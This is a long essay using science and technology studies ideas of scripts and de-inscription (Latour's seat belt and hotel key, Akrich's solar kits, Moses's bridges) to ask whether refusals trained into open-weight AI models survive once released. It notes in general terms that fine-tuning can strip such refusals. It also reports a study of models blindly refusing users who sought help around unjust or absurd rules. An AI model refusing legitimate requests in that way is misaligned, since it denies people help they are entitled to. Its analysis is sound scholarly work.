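# Can norms be built into a released AI model the way designers script artifacts?

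## What is a script in an artifact, and what is a released AI model?

Science and technology studies (STS) combines sociology, history and philosophy to study how people make scientific knowledge and technical objects, and how those objects in turn shape what people do. The field has long examined how designers build expected behavior into things. A speed bump, for instance, slows drivers who would ignore a sign. Users sometimes ignore, bypass or rebuild what designers give them. STS has terms for both the designers' efforts and the users' responses, many of them from the early 1990s.

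AI companies now do something similar when they train a language model, a program that takes in and produces text, to decline certain requests. Some of them then publish the model so that anyone can download and alter it. The older vocabulary of scripts helps readers think about what happens to the refusals after that, but only if they know roughly what such a model is made of.

### Scripts, and what users do with them

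The best-known illustration comes from the French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour. In *Where Are the Missing Masses*, Latour (1992) describes getting into his car one morning in a bad mood and deciding to drive without his seat belt. A red light flashed, then an alarm sounded. It was so shrill that he normally gave in after ten seconds, but that morning he held out for twenty. He then imagines an engineer who connects the ignition to a sensor in the belt, so that the engine will not start until the driver has buckled up (American cars of the 1974 model year had such a device). The irritated driver has his mechanics disconnect the sensor. The engineers respond with a belt that moves aside when the door opens and straps him in when it closes, so he can drive without it only if he leaves the door open.

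Latour uses the word "program" for the course of action the engineers want, which here is that the driver wears a belt whenever the car is moving. The driver's wish to go without one is an "antiprogram." Neither term is a judgment, since in a glossary Latour wrote with his colleague Madeleine Akrich, the labels depend on whose side the analyst starts from. A driver with a good reason to leave the belt off could fairly call the sensor the antiprogram.

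Latour calls what the engineers in the story do delegation, because they hand a job over to a mechanism. He proposes measuring what a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without the sensor, somebody would have to check every driver, or every driver would have to remember and be willing. His main example is a door. A porter can keep it closed but must be paid and supervised. A spring works for free, but it slams the door, and visitors who do not know the building get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but small children and frail old people cannot push against it. Each of these mechanisms depends on an assumption about who will come through the door.

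That assumption is central to Akrich's chapter in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), which also includes Latour's essay. Akrich argues that designers form hypotheses about the skills, motives and tastes of an object's users, among other things, and build those hypotheses into its technical content. She calls this inscription and its product a script. Some scripts can be read from an object's shape, as with an Angolan hoe, an example she borrows from another scholar, which has two handles because it was made for women who carry children on their backs. More often, a script shows only when real users can be compared with the one the designer imagined, as in her fieldwork on electrical equipment in Africa. Objects also come with notices, contracts and advice. Akrich calls these "pre-scriptions", but Latour uses "prescription" for the behavior that a device itself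 imposes, so "accompanying terms" is a less confusing name.

Two further words look alike and mean different things. The joint glossary illustrates the first with a hotel key. A manager wants guests to leave their keys at the front desk, tries asking them, then puts up a written notice, and finally attaches a heavy metal weight to each key. An analyst who looks at the weight and writes down "do not forget to bring the keys back to the front desk" has performed a de-scription: the analyst turns the thing back into the words that it replaced. De-inscription is something that users do. It covers every way in which they withdraw from the behavior that an object expects of them, whether by refusing it, adjusting it or changing the object. A guest who unhooked the weight and pocketed the key would be de-inscribing. (Users who accept the script "subscribe" to it.)

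Later writers often confuse the two and say "de-scription" when they mean the users' revolt. The confusion has some basis in the original texts. One of Akrich's own headings couples "de-scription" with how objects are reinvented and reshaped in use. The glossary also makes the analyst's work depend on users' resistance, because when everything runs smoothly, nobody can see where the script ends and the user's own habits begin. The engineers' intention becomes visible when the sensor is disconnected. The distinction is still worth keeping, because users can undo a script they don't understand, and an analyst can read a script without interfering with the artifact.

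De-inscription can leave the object as it is or alter it. Latour mentions people who hold a door open against its closer with a foot or a carpet. This is a workaround, a way to bypass what the device requires, and the closer works as before once the carpet is gone. His mechanics alter the object itself, so the change is more lasting. Latour has both possibilities in mind when he remarks that "No artifact is idiot-proof". He is discussing a Berlin lock that releases the key only after the tenant has locked the door again. A perverse tenant can still turn the key while the door is open, and the bolt then prevents the door from closing. For Latour, an artifact is always just one part of a program, which also depends on people and other things that may not do what it requires.

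### What the weights hold

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes joined by a very large number of connections. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, developers train the network by showing it examples rather than by writing instructions for the tasks it performs. An algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The model's abilities and tendencies depend on these weights.

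OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents two models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters (learned numbers, including the weights) in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, which would fit on a cheap portable drive. The smaller runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs general text through the network, and the model learns language, facts and skills. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained on trillions of tokens, or fragments of words, and the whole training run took 2.1 million hours of processor time on specialized chips. The developer can also leave material out of the pretraining data, which is called data filtering. OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology.

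Post-training is shorter and shapes how the model behaves. The developer demonstrates good answers, or rewards the model for some outputs and penalizes it for others. Refusal training happens at this stage. OpenAI, for example, trained the gpt-oss models to decline a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice. In the terms of the previous section, the company inscribed a script in the weights.

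Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. Makers do it, and so can anyone else who has the weights. A hospital might fine-tune a model on radiological images, or a community on texts in a language that the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's refusals. This differs from Latour's car, where the factory that installs the sensor and the mechanic who disconnects it do different jobs with different tools. In a language model, training can both instill a norm and remove it. Tampering means changing the weights or internal workings so that safeguards weaken, and a tamper-resistant safeguard is one trained to survive such changes. An altered model is a changed copy published by someone other than the maker.

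Some safeguards sit outside the model's weights. The safety report distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. These may include an external filter, which is separate software that checks what users send or what the model produces and blocks what it classes as harmful. Users may not be able to tell a block by the filter from a refusal by the model. The difference matters when a model is released, because the downloaded file includes the model's tendency to refuse but not the filter on the company's servers. OpenAI therefore warned businesses that they might have to add their own safeguards to match the protections of its hosted products.

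### Hosted and open-weight models

Most people use language models as hosted services. The model runs on computers that the maker or a partner controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The maker can monitor requests and filter them before they reach the model. The maker can also correct a fault for everyone at once, close an account, or withdraw the model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, then run, study, change and share them. According to the safety report, nobody can recall the copies. Platforms that host model files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but a determined person can find it elsewhere or may already have it. The maker can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. OpenAI acknowledges that once the gpt-oss models are released, determined attackers could fine-tune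 them to remove their refusals, and the company could neither add protections nor revoke access.

Some arrangements fall between closed and open-weight release. For example, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API, so they could change the model's behavior while the company kept the weights. Open-weight also differs from open source, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences.

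Releasing a model's weights lets groups that could never afford to train a leading model build on one, lets outside researchers test it, and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and describes their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Any norms the maker builds in therefore have to hold in a capable model that the maker no longer controls.

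### Whose conduct does a refusal govern?

"Norm" here can mean a rule for the model's own conduct, such as not writing malware, or a rule for people, such as not using the model to attack computers. OpenAI keeps the two in separate documents. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave, and its usage policies state what it expects of the people who use its products. The company trains its models towards the *Model Spec*, but admits that they do not yet fully match it. The gpt-oss release also had both kinds of norm, with refusals in the weights and a licence and usage policy alongside the file. The licence and policy are accompanying terms in the sense given above.

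The rules for the model also change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that the company revises as it learns from deployment and public feedback. A developer can bring a revision to every user of a hosted model by retraining it, but a downloaded copy keeps the norms it had when its training ended unless its holder changes them.

A refusal serves both kinds of norm. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals as responses in which a system declines a user's request to maintain safety and ethical standards. (It also notes that scholars of algorithms use "refusal" for people's resistance to technology, which is closer to de-inscription.) When a model declines to write malware, it follows the rule for its own conduct and withholds help from a person who may be about to break the rule for users. Latour's test of delegation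 shows how much work the refusal replaces. Without it, the maker would need staff to read and judge requests, or would have to trust people to follow the usage policy.

But one norm can hold while the other fails. A person whom one model refuses may get the same help from another, so the misuse happens even though the first model behaved as intended. A model may also refuse someone who was doing nothing wrong. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) collected responses from 18 model configurations in 7 families to users who wanted help getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed for justified exceptions. Another model sorted the answers. The tested models routinely refused, whether or not the rule was defensible. In 57.5% of cases they discussed the reasons that undermined the rule but still declined to help. Such refusals script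 the user's behavior as well as the model's, and the user's antiprogram may be justified.

Suppose the maker of an open-weight model trains it to refuse some requests, and some of the people who download the weights want to remove the refusals. They have a complete copy and can try as many times as they like without the maker watching. The first question is whether the model still refuses after they have tried, and if not, how much skill and money the change took. The second is whether, where the refusals fail, anything else the maker can do, such as leaving knowledge out of the training data or attaching terms to the download, can still keep people from the uses that the refusals were meant to prevent.

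## What decides whether a built-in script holds?

People can tamper with a device at home unobserved, much as they can with a downloaded model. Some devices still secure the behavior their designers wanted, while irritated customers quickly defeat others. Here, a script "holds" when most users of an object keep behaving as its designers expected, including those who would rather not.

Akrich's fieldwork is useful for this question because she listened to manufacturers describe their products and then followed what became of products like them in Africa and French Polynesia. Her accounts are short and, apart from one company's figures, contain few numbers, so they are better evidence of how a script can fail than of how often it does.

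### The lighting kit

The photoelectric lighting kit ran on sunlight, and a French government agency gave it to poorer countries. In *Comment décrire les objets techniques?*, an earlier French version of the chapter, Akrich (1987) identifies the agency as the AFME, which promoted new energy sources. Informants had told the AFME that these countries badly needed lighting, and the agency also wanted to help French solar cell makers create a market. The manufacturers described the kit as very simple, with a panel that produced electricity, a battery that stored it and a lamp that used it.

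In Africa, the people who installed and maintained the kits struggled with details that had seemed unimportant to Akrich before she left Paris. The wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so it was hard to fit a kit to a larger room. Shops outside the capital stocked neither the right fluorescent tubes nor the sealed batteries. Users familiar with ordinary batteries asked when to add water. The only switch was on the lamp itself, which usually hung out of reach.

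The contractor also forbade users to call a local electrician and promised to come twice a year instead. The panel produced direct current, which has a positive and a negative pole, and nothing on the kit marked which was which. Local electricians were used to alternating current, where that distinction doesn't arise, and he worried that they would make a wrong connection, which could ruin the equipment.

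The designers had a reason for each of these choices. Converting the current would have used up much of the power, and longer wires would have wasted more of it. The sealed batteries and odd plugs kept people from interfering. The designers left out a separate switch because they thought it might become a point of "illicit entry" into the system. Akrich explains this caution by noting that the users weren't the customers. The manufacturers had to satisfy the agency, and the agency had to satisfy the governments that received the gift, so both cared most that the kit would work whatever anyone did to it.

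The designers succeeded in a narrow sense, since Akrich describes no one in Africa who got past the plugs. But the same measures shut out the electricians and traders who would normally have repaired the kit, sold parts for it and found new buyers. In the French text, Akrich remarks that features meant to restrict people ended up repelling them. By 1992 she thought the main danger was that nobody would use the kit. Measures that protect a script can therefore also discourage people from using the artifact.

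### The regulator and the fuse

In French Polynesia, users did want what the solar equipment provided, and the designers had a real problem to solve. Running a battery too low wears it out sooner, and overcharging can ruin the solar cell. Akrich describes three possible solutions. The designers could have given users a meter and let them plan their consumption, but they didn't believe people would put the battery's limits before their own wishes. They could have built a bigger system at a higher price. Instead they installed an electronic regulator that cut off the household's current when the charge fell too low and restored it only when the battery had recovered. Non-standard plugs were again used to prevent a bypass.

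The regulator was flawed because a battery's charge is hard to measure, and voltage is only a rough guide. The cuts seemed arbitrary to the households. When the power went off while they were watching television, they would telephone the electrician.

The electrician was tired of evening repairs, so he fitted a fused circuit alongside the regulator. When the regulator cut the current, the household could bypass it with the fuse, and he didn't have to come until the next morning. The regulator stayed in place, so this was a workaround. The customers needed no skill to benefit from it, and the electrician, who did have the skill, was acting in his own interest.

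### The generator

In rural Senegal, Akrich found small generators whose script nobody had to defend. An administration bought them for village youth groups, sometimes with lights, a record player or a loudspeaker. The groups used them for their own events, lent them to members who paid for fuel and oil, and rented them to other villagers on the same terms. Part of the rent went to the group and part to whoever transported the machine.

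She traces this small economy to two ordinary components, a metal trailer and a fuel tank. The trailer let people move the generator to whoever wanted it. The tank separated the purchase price from the running costs, so the administration could buy the generator and the users could pay to run it, with almost no negotiation. It also linked each borrower's spending to their use. A solar panel has no similar measure, because its output depends on the climate and latitude, however people use it. Its promoters in Polynesia found it hard to divide the costs between a buyer and a user.

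The arrangement had limits. Teachers in one village needed light for evening classes but never considered renting the generator. Still, the generator fitted well even though it was made for other people and other climates, while the kit designed specifically for poor countries fitted badly. The generator's makers had scripted very little about who would use it or for what, so the villagers could work out the rest for themselves.

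### The meters

The builders of the electricity network in the Ivory Coast were far more ambitious. Village elders traditionally held the land in common and allotted it according to need, and families might move. The authorities would electrify a village only once it had permanently divided its land into private plots and public space, because the lines were to run over public land. Villagers could refuse, but they wanted electricity, and Akrich reports that they also expected better teachers, an improved health service and more development projects to follow. In recently built towns, the authorities collected local taxes through the electricity bill.

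Every subscriber had a meter, so the company could add up the readings and compare the electricity it billed in a district with the electricity it supplied there. In early 1985 its newspaper raised the alarm about Abobo, a poor suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers. The ratio of billed to supplied electricity, which the company called the rate of return, had dropped from 0.93 to 0.87 within a year. The company sent in teams of agents, in what the newspaper called a strike-force operation.

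The ratio showed the company how much it was losing and in which district, but not who was responsible. According to Akrich, a fall in the ratio could mean illegal connections, corrupt employees or a trade in meters. A household could block one type of meter, the so-called Russian meter, with just a tap, and then use electricity without paying. But these meters also broke down on their own, so an agent who found a stopped one couldn't tell sabotage from a defect. The company told its agents to replace stopped meters and not to penalize the owners.

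Despite the losses, the company was in a much stronger position than the makers of the lighting kit. When a kit failed, the manufacturers blamed the users for misusing it and the users blamed the manufacturers for designing it badly, and neither could establish that the other was at fault. Akrich finds it hard to imagine how anyone could plausibly defend an illegal connection by blaming the network. Villages had settled their land titles to get the grid, it served only permanent buildings, and shops had opened to sell electrical goods. She calls the result a "double irreversibility" because the network had become a physical part of the landscape and accusations could go only from the company to the customer.

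### From words to force

Latour's everyday examples concern a choice that all these designers faced, between asking people to behave and arranging things so that they do. In *Technology is Society Made Durable*, Latour (1991) returns to the hotel manager who wants his keys back. Latour treats everything the manager adds to this wish as a "load": the order to leave the key, the sign that carries it, the "please", and finally the metal weight. The number of loads the manager needs depends on how careless, stubborn or clever his guests are. If a guest breaks the ring between key and weight, the hotel can solder the next one, which Latour calls an anti-anti-program. A guard who searched everyone at the door would save every key but drive customers away, so the manager accepts losing a few keys.

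The sign gets keys back from guests who do what the manager asks. The metal weight also gets them back from guests who can't read the sign, don't care about the hotel or have never thought about the manager's reasons, because they want the lump out of their pockets.

In another version of the story, the manager trusts the weight too much. He stops putting up signs and reminding guests, and relies on the weight alone. He wins over a few more guests, then gets disgusted and gives up. The rest walk around the city with the key and weight, and nobody knows any longer what he wants from them. Hotels do use such weights, but Latour invented both sequences, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it. The second is still a useful warning, because most people who retell the story leave it out and remember only that the weight worked after requests had failed.

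In the 1992 essay, Latour uses a road to show the range of ways to make drivers slow down. Careful drivers slow down when they see men at work. For the others, engineers can add a sign, a flag, or someone to wave the flag. Latour once slowed down for a flagman that turned out to be a machine. At the far end of the range is the speed bump, which breaks the suspension of a driver who ignores it. Parisians park across painted lines and on fifteen-centimeter curbs, so the city put heavy blocks along its sidewalks.

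Force has drawbacks as well. A speed bump slows ambulances too, and an automatic door closer is a nuisance to furniture movers and anyone with full hands. Machinery also breaks down. The essay begins with a door in Paris where someone had put up a handwritten notice saying that the door closer was "on strike" and begging people, for God's sake, to keep the door closed. The mechanism had replaced a request, and when it failed, somebody had to go back to asking, though the door was open when Latour came past.

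### Strength and irreversibility

In *Inscribing Behaviour in Information Infrastructure Standards*, Hanseth and Monteiro (1997) bring these ideas closer to a measure by treating the strength of an inscription as the effort it takes to oppose it or work around it. They studied an attempt to replace paper forms in Norwegian health care with standard electronic messages.

The pharmacies wanted every electronic prescription to include a six-digit code for the drug, so that they could link prescriptions to their orders for new stock. Doctors had always written brand or type names instead, and looking up codes would have been more work than writing a paper prescription. The project hoped to win them over with a list that contained the codes along with prices and equivalent drugs, which the doctors did want. But the list belonged to the national drug depot, which was not part of the project. The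 list also included confidential information on profit margins, and the depot would not give it away. Although the code was part of the standard, nobody could get doctors to supply it. In a trial that began in late 1995 with one doctor and one pharmacy, the doctor sent ordinary brand names and the pharmacy's staff matched them to codes by hand. The staff were to telephone whenever a name was incomplete or misspelled.

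A private laboratory called Fürst had found doctors much easier to persuade. Monteiro and Hanseth (2018) report in *Social shaping of information infrastructure*, a text from the mid-1990s, that the laboratory paid software firms to connect doctors' record systems to its own. It gave doctors the service free and paid for their modems. Each doctor received about 20 test results a day and no longer had to type them in. The laboratory gained many customers.

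In Monteiro and Hanseth's account, designers usually strengthen a script by adding to it. A company that wants a certain work routine can train its staff, then write a manual, and then build the routine into its software, but it can't know in advance how much will be enough. They reinterpret an earlier study of consultants who followed a software tool in almost every detail. They argue that the tool alone would not have achieved this, and that the firm's career paths, guidelines and working methods all encouraged the same behavior. They add that other studies more often found people ignoring such tools.

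The distance between designers and users also matters. Monteiro and Hanseth expect designers who work close to users to be able to surround an object with more of these supports. Users who are far from the designers have more room to do something else with it. This argument is theoretical, but it agrees with what happened to the solar equipment. Developers who release a model for anyone to download are among the designers furthest from their users.

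They think an inscription is harder to avoid when everything around it has become more irreversible. They borrow this idea from the French sociologist Michel Callon, who judged irreversibility by how far it has become impossible to return to a time when a solution was only one of several, and by how far that solution shapes the ones people adopt later. The Internet Protocol, the set of rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, is hard to reverse by both measures. Engineers had been working on a new version since 1990, and even the modest revision they expected to settle on required changes to 58 other internet standards.

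The Norwegian messages followed EDIFACT, a United Nations standard for electronic business documents, which was almost as hard to abandon. Its specification ran to 500 pages, while the first private laboratory systems had handled nearly the same information with a one-page format. One software firm proposed that doctors stick a barcode on a paper prescription, but the project apparently never examined the idea in detail. Committees, consultants and software suppliers had all organized their work around the standard. A separate system for hospital waiting lists, however, used its own format without trouble. Hanseth and Monteiro attribute this to the small number of organizations involved, none of which needed the standard's backing against a competitor.

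Hanseth and Monteiro also object to the hotel story as a general model. The hotel manager knows what he wants and tries one device after another until he gets it. In Norway, nobody understood how the pieces fitted together, and some of the strongest effects were accidents. For example, EDIFACT's complexity kept ordinary users out of the committees, although no one seems to have planned that. Hanseth and Monteiro acknowledge that they had limited material on whether users followed the standards in daily work, so their study is stronger on how scripts get into standards than on how well they hold afterwards.

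Latour doubts that anything becomes fully irreversible. He denies that an innovation ever sustains itself, because someone always has to maintain it and keep its supporters together. His disagreement with Callon is smaller than it looks, because Callon's tests treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. The Ivorian grid was nearly impossible to remove, but the company still had to send agents into Abobo.

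### Five conditions, and cases that fit them badly

None of these authors lists the conditions under which a script holds. The five below are a synthesis of their cases and not Akrich's own list. A script is more likely to hold when:

1. undoing it costs more than it gains;
2. users want what comes with it;
3. no skilled third party can undo it for others;
4. the supplier can see defection and answer it;
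5. other arrangements depend on it.

*Deterrents and gains.* Whether people defy a script depends as much on what they would gain as on what deters them. Deterrents include what people fear may happen, which is harder to estimate than the price of a fuse and an hour's work. A driver needs no tools to run a red light, and no barrier stops the car. Yet Latour says that the Parisians who park on curbs usually obey red lights, at least where sensors adjust the lights to the traffic. He thinks they imagine the collision, or the police. Gains vary too. A guest has no use for a room key in the middle of a city, so a modest weight is enough to get it returned. The Polynesian regulator had to withstand more, because people were annoyed each time they lost the television halfway through an evening.

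Demand for what comes with a script supports it only when people can't get the benefit without the restriction. In Polynesia, households wanted a way round the regulator because they wanted electricity so much, and the fuse gave them the current without the cut-off. Anyone in Abobo who tapped a meter had the same motive. Fürst's doctors had no reason to separate the benefit from the restriction, because the laboratory's format was no burden to them. A script can also work without demand, as the hotel weight does, though it gives guests nothing they want. For a released model, the equivalent question is whether someone can remove the refusals and keep the abilities, and only experiments can answer it.

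*Skilled third parties.* It is hard to keep out the experts who would defeat a device without also losing those who would repair it, because they are usually the same people. The electricians in Polynesia and the mechanics who disconnected the seat-belt sensor are reasons to exclude experts, but the makers of the lighting kit did exclude them, and that was much of what was wrong with it. The Ivorian company still billed for 87 percent of the electricity even though, if its suspicions were right, skilled help with meters and illegal connections was plentiful in Abobo, perhaps from its own employees. This may be partly because someone had to visit each house and repeat the work. With a released model, an expert needs to alter the file only once, because anyone can then copy the result.

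*Seeing and answering defection.* A speed bump needs no supervision because it immediately jolts everyone who drives over it. Supervision matters more for devices that a user can quietly disable, though even then it may not be enough. The company in Abidjan could see its losses but didn't know whom to charge. In Polynesia, the person best placed to report the bypass was the one who had installed it. The hotel guard in Latour's story would see everything, but nobody would want to stay there. Suppliers therefore need to find defectors at a reasonable cost and respond without ruining the product for everyone else. The maker of a downloaded model usually doesn't have even an aggregate figure like the Abidjan company's district total.

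*Dependence.* The Senegalese youth groups built rentals, transport and parties around their generator, so by this test it was well protected. But the villagers made those arrangements, and dependence preserves what people do with an object, which may have little to do with what its designers intended. In the Ivory Coast, tax collectors and shopkeepers needed the power lines to stay, but neither needed a particular household to pay for every unit it used. Dependence therefore preserved the grid without making customers honest, and unpaid consumption could grow. Communication standards come closer to what a designer would want, because other people depend on the compliance itself. A doctor whose system doesn't follow the agreed format can't exchange messages with the laboratory.

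## Is the norm in the object or in how people use it?

Anyone who calls a weighted hotel key or a trained refusal a script assumes that designers can put a norm into an object and that the norm stays there when the object changes hands. Some scholars of technology think this is obviously true, and others think it's a mistake. Their best-known dispute is about a set of bridges near New York. The disagreement matters for released AI models because each side has a different view of what people change when they modify an object.

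### The bridges over the parkways

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner describes about two hundred overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades, supposedly made them too low for twelve-foot buses to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by public transport, away from his park at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a rail extension to the beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and its appeal is that the bridges would go on excluding people long after Moses died.

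Winner makes two claims that his readers often confuse. The bolder claim is that some technologies require, or at least strongly favor, a particular kind of authority. He thinks the atom bomb needs a strict chain of command under any government, while advocates of solar power argue only that it suits a decentralized society. His more moderate claim is that a design can settle a dispute within a community, and he has better examples of this than the bridges. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II put molding machines into his Chicago factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings than his skilled workers had, at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time he had used them to destroy the workers' union.

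McCormick acted deliberately, but the moderate claim doesn't require intent. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests a row of tomatoes in one pass. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large growers. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knows of nobody who calls this a plot. The harvester is his strongest example, because its size and price favored large farms regardless of what anyone intended or thought about it. He concludes that people have the most choice when a technology is new, and that the "original flexibility vanishes" once they have committed equipment, money and habits to it.

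In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) found the story about the bridges weak. As far as he could tell, the evidence for Moses's motive consisted of two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured a single bridge and assumed that the others were just as low. The planner spoke to Caro almost half a century later. Park authorities across the country already kept buses and trucks off parkways. Black families could reach the Long Island beaches by ordinary roads or by a railway that had run since 1877, yet Jones Beach stayed white, so something other than the bridges must have kept them away. In 1951 Moses told the mayor that an 80-cent fare was making poorer families go to Coney Island instead.

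Later measurements restored some support for Caro's account. Campanella (2017), in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. They averaged 107.6 inches eastbound, just under nine feet (NYC Urbanism, *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*). But Campanella also confirms that all the early parkways banned buses to protect the scenery. Low bridges could matter even with a ban in place, because a legislature can repeal a ban in a day and the bridges would keep blocking buses until they were rebuilt. Still, nobody has established what Moses wanted.

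Joerges argues, beyond the case of Moses, that the power people see in a building or device comes from authorization rather than form. Authorization covers who owns the thing, who may use it and who has the right to speak for it. Car owners may use a parkway and bus companies may not because of a rule, which would apply whatever the height of the bridges. This explains Jones Beach well, but it is less convincing for the tomato harvester, because small farmers had every right to buy one.

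### Objects as texts

Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper thought Joerges had repeated Winner's mistake. Their reply, *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999), rejects the idea that better history could settle what the bridges do. They treat artifacts much as literary critics treat texts, whose meaning depends on their readers. They call the bridge story an urban legend that nobody can ever bring to a close, and hold that technology "does and does not have politics". Joerges quotes them at length in his response, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999).

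There is more to their argument than the slogan suggests, because nobody directly observes a bridge's effect on a society. Somebody has to count who came to the beach, decide which absences amount to exclusion, and attribute them to the bridges rather than the fare. Woolgar had already complained in 1991 that writers like Winner call the effects of technology contentious and then report one effect as plain fact. The same objection would also apply to Joerges if he offered his own version as the true one, but he answers that he never did. He says he chose revisionist historians carefully, to argue against theories of control, and that others could tell his story differently too.

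The story's later history also favors Woolgar and Cooper, who thought it would live on, over Joerges, who expected people to cite it less. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) opens with the bridges and cites Woolgar and Cooper next to Winner, as though they had confirmed the story. Even Winner has changed it. In his new preface to *The whale and the reactor* (2020), the bridges cross the Long Island Expressway, a different road, which Moses built to relieve congestion.

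But an object can stay fixed however much the story about it changes. Joerges mentions reports of buses that tried to pass under one of the low bridges and had their roofs torn open. This would happen even if the driver admired the bridge as landscape architecture.

In *The Question of Technology, or How Organizations Inscribe the World*, Joerges and Czarniawska (1998) use a bottle of mineral water to examine how far the comparison with texts can go. Its label carries a brand name, a chemical analysis and a request not to litter, all of which a thirsty person can ignore. Its cap has a perforation that breaks when someone twists it the right way. Few people could describe the perforation, although they know how to twist the cap. They call features like this technical norms, meaning prescriptions that an organization imposes and that refer to a measurement or a formal procedure. The 220-volt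 standard is another example. Such norms are unusual texts because they work best when nobody reads them.

They also doubt that an organization can build responsibility or creativity into a machine, because no measurement can establish that an action was responsible. Language models complicate this claim. Developers train refusals partly on people's judgments about requests, so something of those judgments enters the weights. But developers can measure how often a model refuses a set of test requests, and a high refusal rate doesn't establish that the model is responsible. Pattison and Manuali's models could explain what was wrong with an unjust rule and still decline to help.

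Joerges and Czarniawska prefer the image of a palimpsest, a parchment that scribes scraped clean and wrote on again. This image fits a language model better than it fits a bottle or a bridge, since fine-tuning modifies a network that keeps much of what it learned before. Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024) use a similar image in *The problem of alignment*. They describe alignment, the developers' term for making a model behave as people want, as laying a normative structure over a statistical model.

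### What people can and cannot make of a thing

In her chapter in Bijker and Law's collection, Akrich rejects both technological determinism and social constructivism. She objects that determinists overlook everything an object has to bring together before it can have an effect, and that constructivists deny that objects put up any resistance. In her account, the designer proposes roles that people must be persuaded to take on. If nobody does, the designer's plan remains a fantasy. This account fits the solar lighting kit well but a low bridge less well, because the bridge stops a bus even if the driver hasn't agreed to any role.

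In *Technologies, Texts and Affordances* (2001), the British sociologist Ian Hutchby used the concept of "affordance" to describe what the object itself contributes. He took the term from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what a thing makes possible for a particular creature. A rock can give a reptile shade and hide an insect from a hunter. Its properties are the same for both, but what it affords depends on the animal. Hutchby used the idea against the view of technology as text. People can read an object in many ways, he argued, but its properties limit which readings they can act on.

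Some affordances constrain people more than others. Brey (2005) cites the observation that a sofa with separate cushions gives each sitter a personal space. People can still lie across the cushions, but they can't get a twelve-foot bus under a nine-foot bridge.

*Users as Agents of Technological Change* (1996), by Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch, gives the best-known case of users who found a new reading that worked. Farm families in the early twentieth-century United States jacked up the back of a car, ran a belt from a wheel, and used the engine to grind corn, saw wood, pump water or do the laundry. They found these uses after manufacturers had largely settled what a car was for. The practice died out as tractors and electric motors became common. If Winner meant that flexibility disappears for good, these families are a counterexample. They are also good evidence for Hutchby, since the belt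 worked only because a car, unlike a horse cart, has an engine that turns its wheels.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek objects to the idea of scripts because it keeps leading the analyst back to the designer. His example in *Artifacts and Attachment* (2005) is a revolving door that its designers meant to keep out draughts, but that also keeps out people in wheelchairs, which nobody intended. Verbeek thinks one can understand that effect without knowing how the door came to have it.

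He also argues that the effect arises between the door and a person, not in the door itself, so the same door lets one visitor in and makes another disabled, though neither has misread it. Verbeek adds that objects shape what people experience as well as what they do. Someone who drives to work can't smell or hear the fields that a cyclist passes through.

Hristova and colleagues asked ChatGPT to act as an editor and gave it fragments of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. It removed language that it treated as anomalous, though presumably nobody at OpenAI intended it to correct Joyce. The researchers also point out that users adapt to a model by learning to phrase questions and add instructions in ways that it handles well. One novel and one chatbot are weak evidence for a general tendency, but they do show that a model can impose a norm on its users that isn't in anyone's policy.

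### One model and three kinds of value

Winner and Joerges argued about what Moses wanted, what the bridges were like and what happened at the beach, often all at once. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel separates these matters for AI in *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2020). He calls the values that designers hope to build in "intended" and the values that come about in use "realized". Between them are "embodied" values. An object embodies a value if its designed properties can help bring that value about in suitable circumstances, and can do so because people designed the object for that value.

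Under this definition, intentions that leave no trace in the design don't count, and neither do unintended side effects. The revolving door therefore excludes wheelchair users without embodying their exclusion. The bridges embody segregation only if Moses intended it, and historians can't settle whether he did. Whether the bridges caused segregation depends on who could still get to the beach, and on that question Joerges has the stronger argument.

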